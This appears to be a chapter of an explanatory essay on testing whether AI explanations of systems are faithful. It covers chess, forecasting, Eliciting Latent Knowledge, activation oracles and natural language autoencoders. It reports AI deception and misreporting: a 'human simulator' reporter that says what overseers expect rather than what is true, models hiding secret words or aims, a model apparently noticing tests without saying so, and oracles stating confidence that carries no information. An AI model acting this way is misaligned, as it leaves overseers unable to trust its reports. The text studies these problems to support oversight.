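| Measure | QUEEN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2697 | 2071 | 2201 |
| Predicted lines without a mistake, in puzzles | 68.8% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
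| Choice of moves to discuss | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.55 |
| Use of chess concepts, without inventions | 2.76 | 3.61 | 3.30 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.98 |

The strongest of the three players was the worst at describing its play. The researchers explain that self-improvement cannot teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described, and that invented patterns can carry over from one round to the next.

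None of these measures compares the prose with what happened inside Leela. Without Leela's activations, an early version of QUEEN avoided a mistake on the first move in only 9.7% of puzzles, compared with 73.9% with them. QUEEN's play therefore depends heavily on the activations, but its prose could still misdescribe them.

QUEEN also explains its own choice of move, which may not be Leela's. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues welcome this as evidence that QUEEN does not simply copy Leela's move and invent reasons for it. But someone who relies on Leela would often receive reasons for a move that Leela did not choose.

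### Testing a report by prediction

Even without a record of reasons, researchers can measure a report's simulatability, as the study of simulated rescue agents did with human readers. They need only a system that they can run:

gain = accuracy with the report − accuracy without it

If readers predict 60% of outputs correctly without a report and 70% with one, the gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the normalised gain is 25%.

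In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to forecasts of yearly data such as tourism figures, replacing the human reader with GPT-4. In the direct version, a forecasting model predicts the next values and a language model explains the forecast. GPT-4 then has to guess the forecast from the past values and the explanation. The explanation is rated by how close the guess is to the forecast.

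An explanation might help with only one series, so a second version of the test checks whether it generalises. GPT-4 writes a program that generates a new series to fit the explanation. The forecasting model then forecasts this series, and GPT-4 uses the original explanation to guess the forecast.

The table shows the errors of DeepAR, a forecasting model, on the tourism data. An error of 0 means a perfect forecast, and 2 is the worst possible error.

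| What GPT-4 received with the past values | Original series | New series |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.455 | 0.487 |
| An explanation of a random forecast | 0.341 | 0.287 |
| An explanation of the real forecast | 0.291 | 0.205 |

The explanation of the real forecast helped most, but an explanation of a random forecast produced about 70% of the same improvement. On the original series, this share ranged from 43% to 92% across three datasets and five forecasting models. Aksu and colleagues attribute the effect to how they produced the explanations. Their software first calculated the trend, seasonal pattern and average of the past values, which help a reader regardless of the forecast.

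The explanations can also reveal the forecast. One describes the forecast as continuing a moderate decline, so GPT-4 can predict a decline without learning anything about why the forecasting model expects one. The new series only partly solves this problem, because GPT-4 designs it to fit the explanation.

The result also depends on the reader. Llama 3 predicted the forecasts about equally well with and without explanations, so the researchers chose GPT-4, whose predictions improved with them. In a small study with 20 examples, people's guesses improved by 5% with explanations the test had classified as useful and worsened by 11% with the others.

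### Good predictions from the wrong reason

A report can help readers predict a system and still give the wrong cause. Suppose a system closes a harbour whenever gusts exceed 100 km/h, but its reports give high waves as the reason. Strong wind usually brings high waves, so readers who believe the reports will predict most closures correctly. But on a calm day with a heavy swell from a distant storm, they will predict a closure that doesn't happen. A test can reveal the error only if its designers think to include such days.

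Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked language models to judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted the first models' answers for similar cases. Seeing the explanations improved these predictions, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the top models in each of five families, the average gain was 30–36% with their own explanations and 28–33% with the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that a model's own explanations contain information about it that an outsider's do not. But a reporting model that describes another system is also an outsider, and it could produce most of the gain by guessing sensibly at the reasons.

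Averages can also hide harmful explanations. Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car continue straight, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

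Prediction tests reveal a false reason only if testers can find a case where it leads to a wrong prediction. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a harder situation, where the system represents facts that people cannot see. In their example, a model predicts what a camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, the video may look fine while something terrible happens out of view. The model may represent the tampering internally, because it affects the picture, but it outputs only the predicted video.

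A second model, the reporter, could read the predictor's activations and answer questions about them in words. People would train it on questions whose answers they know. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor represents. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. An invented example about a parcel in a storeroom shows the difference:

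| What happens | What the video shows | Translator: is the parcel there? | Human simulator: is the parcel there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The parcel | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the parcel | An empty shelf | No | No |
| A thief takes the parcel and puts a photo of the full shelf in front of the camera | The parcel | No | Yes |

The first two cases don't distinguish the reporters. The third case could, but people who see only the video would mark "Yes" as correct and so reward the wrong reporter. Like the plausible falsehoods in the loan letters, the human simulator's answers match what people expect. A SHAP table can expose a false letter, but here the only evidence is inside the predictor.

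The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A predictor may divide the world in ways people have no words for, and even an honest translator would have trouble describing them.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (June 2026) formalize this problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world, so an honest answer can be wrong. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding correct answers might seem a good way to train honesty.

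One example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about the temperature but not about sunshine, which no instrument measured. They can only hope that honesty about the temperature will carry over to sunshine.

The theorem shows that training on feedback about answers cannot guarantee this. The argument has four steps:

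1. During training, the evaluator who marks the answers makes no mistakes, so the honest answer is always the one the evaluator believes.
2. An honest system and a system that simulates the evaluator therefore both receive full reward.
3. A training method that accepts any system with full reward may produce either one.
4. In a new situation where the evaluator would be wrong, the two systems give different answers.

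The result is worse if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. A system that simulates the evaluator then earns more reward than an honest one, and every system that earns the maximum reward is a simulator.

The title of the paper is stronger than the theorem. Training with a perfect evaluator may still produce an honest system, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will. The theorem also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The practical problem is harder than the one in the proof because it also requires mapping between two models of the world.

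People can still measure more, and developers can use information from inside the system. A second camera would expose the photo in the storeroom. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers could only infer from the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The theorem covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. The researchers suggest using feedback from the system's internals as future work.

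### Putting activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained several on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether the text that produced an activation was positive in sentiment. The oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholders. At each placeholder, software rescales one of the other model's activations and adds it to the oracle's own.

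An oracle tested on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it named the word in 21% of cases. The best earlier method of reading activations named it in 4%.

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that avoids this. It uses two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in words. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction loss:

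loss = average of ‖*h* − *r*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *r* is the rebuilt one, and ‖*h* − *r*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the reconstructor returns (2, 3). The loss is 1² + 1² = 2. If the average activation is (1, 1), always guessing that average would give a loss of 2² + 3² = 13. The description therefore removes 1 − 2/13, or about 85%, of that error. Over many activations of three Claude models, descriptions removed 60–80% of the error.

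The loss does not require readable English, so the two models could develop a code that only they can decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

Anthropic used the method in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, although it had not said so. The researchers could not check this directly, but such descriptions appeared more often for tests than for real conversations, and less often when the test prompts were more realistic.

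The oracles and autoencoders in these studies all describe language models. An autoencoder's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model they describe, so the method works only if that model can already write, which a protein predictor or an image detector cannot do. For such systems, a connection like QUEEN's seems more promising. It learned to read a chess network by training on questions whose answers software could check. For proteins, the questions could be about distances between residues.

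### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their example, the first part of a description names the apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second gives its supposed purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The first part may already tell the reconstructor which activation to rebuild. The second could then be removed, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the loss. This is because the loss measures how accurately the activation is rebuilt, whether or not the description is true.

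There is some evidence that true claims in a description help reconstruction more than false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from descriptions, reconstruction got worse by a larger amount if the claim was true. They therefore expected training to reduce false claims, but it did not. All the claims they removed were about the text the model had read, so, as Šekrst and Geld point out, claims about what the model was thinking remain untested.

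In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more badly written sentences. In descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the claims were absent from the source text or contradicted it.

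Some of these claims may still be true of the activation, because a plan to end the next line with "rabbit", for example, need not appear in the text so far. Others are plainly wrong. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and included other made-up details.

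This explains how such descriptions can be both useful and unreliable. Given only the descriptions from the released autoencoders, another language model picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 97–99% of the time. As with simulatability, successful prediction is only weak evidence that each statement is true.

Lek and colleagues also found that the loss can fail to reward an informative description. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right. If a description narrows this to left or right, the average of the remaining directions is still zero, so the best single guess has the same expected loss as before. Their alternative rewards a description for narrowing the possibilities. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness, but it still does not check claims against the source text.

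### Confidence that carries no information

Readers could cope with a high error rate if the verbalizer marked its doubtful answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether four activation oracles could do this on the secret-word task, which has 20 possible words. The tests used 6,000 samples for each oracle and each way of measuring confidence.

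The table shows how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the confidence | Score across the four oracles |
|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability it gives to the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 |
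| Agreement between 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Its probabilities for the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the oracles repeat a pattern seen in chat models, which tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. The other measures show that the oracles contain information about their own uncertainty, but the scores they write do not reflect it. An overseer should therefore ignore statements such as "I am 95% confident in this reading" and ask for a measure calculated from repeated answers or probabilities.

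Scoring the 20 words also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%, because the oracle could no longer answer with a generic word such as "secret". But scoring requires a list of possible answers, which someone who wants to know why an engine chose a move, or whether a model has a hidden aim, usually doesn't have. Checking whether repeated samples agree needs no list, but it misses any mistake the oracle makes every time.

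### Changing the system to test a reason

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the thing it refers to and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Šekrst and Geld describe how researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's internals suggested that it first identified Texas and then the state's capital, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to California's capital.

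Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it wrote a couplet. The description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time. This supports the description, although the failures show that it captured only part of the plan.

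Such tests are hardest to do on models in real use, where people most need them. To check whether a model is hiding an aim, researchers have to know what behaviour would reveal it. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers know the right answer when they plant a hidden aim in a test model, but not when they test a model in real use.

Testers can check explanations of many specialist systems by changing the input instead of the internals. Suppose a language model explains that a chess engine moved its queen because a bishop was attacking it. A tester can remove the bishop and run the engine again. If the engine still moves the queen to the same square, the attack was probably not the main reason. If it chooses another move, the explanation has passed one test. But removing a bishop changes much else in the position, so the tester should also try moving the bishop or blocking its path. The engine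 needs only seconds for each variation. A weather model takes longer, and the tester would need a simulator that reproduces the original situation for a robot that has already acted.
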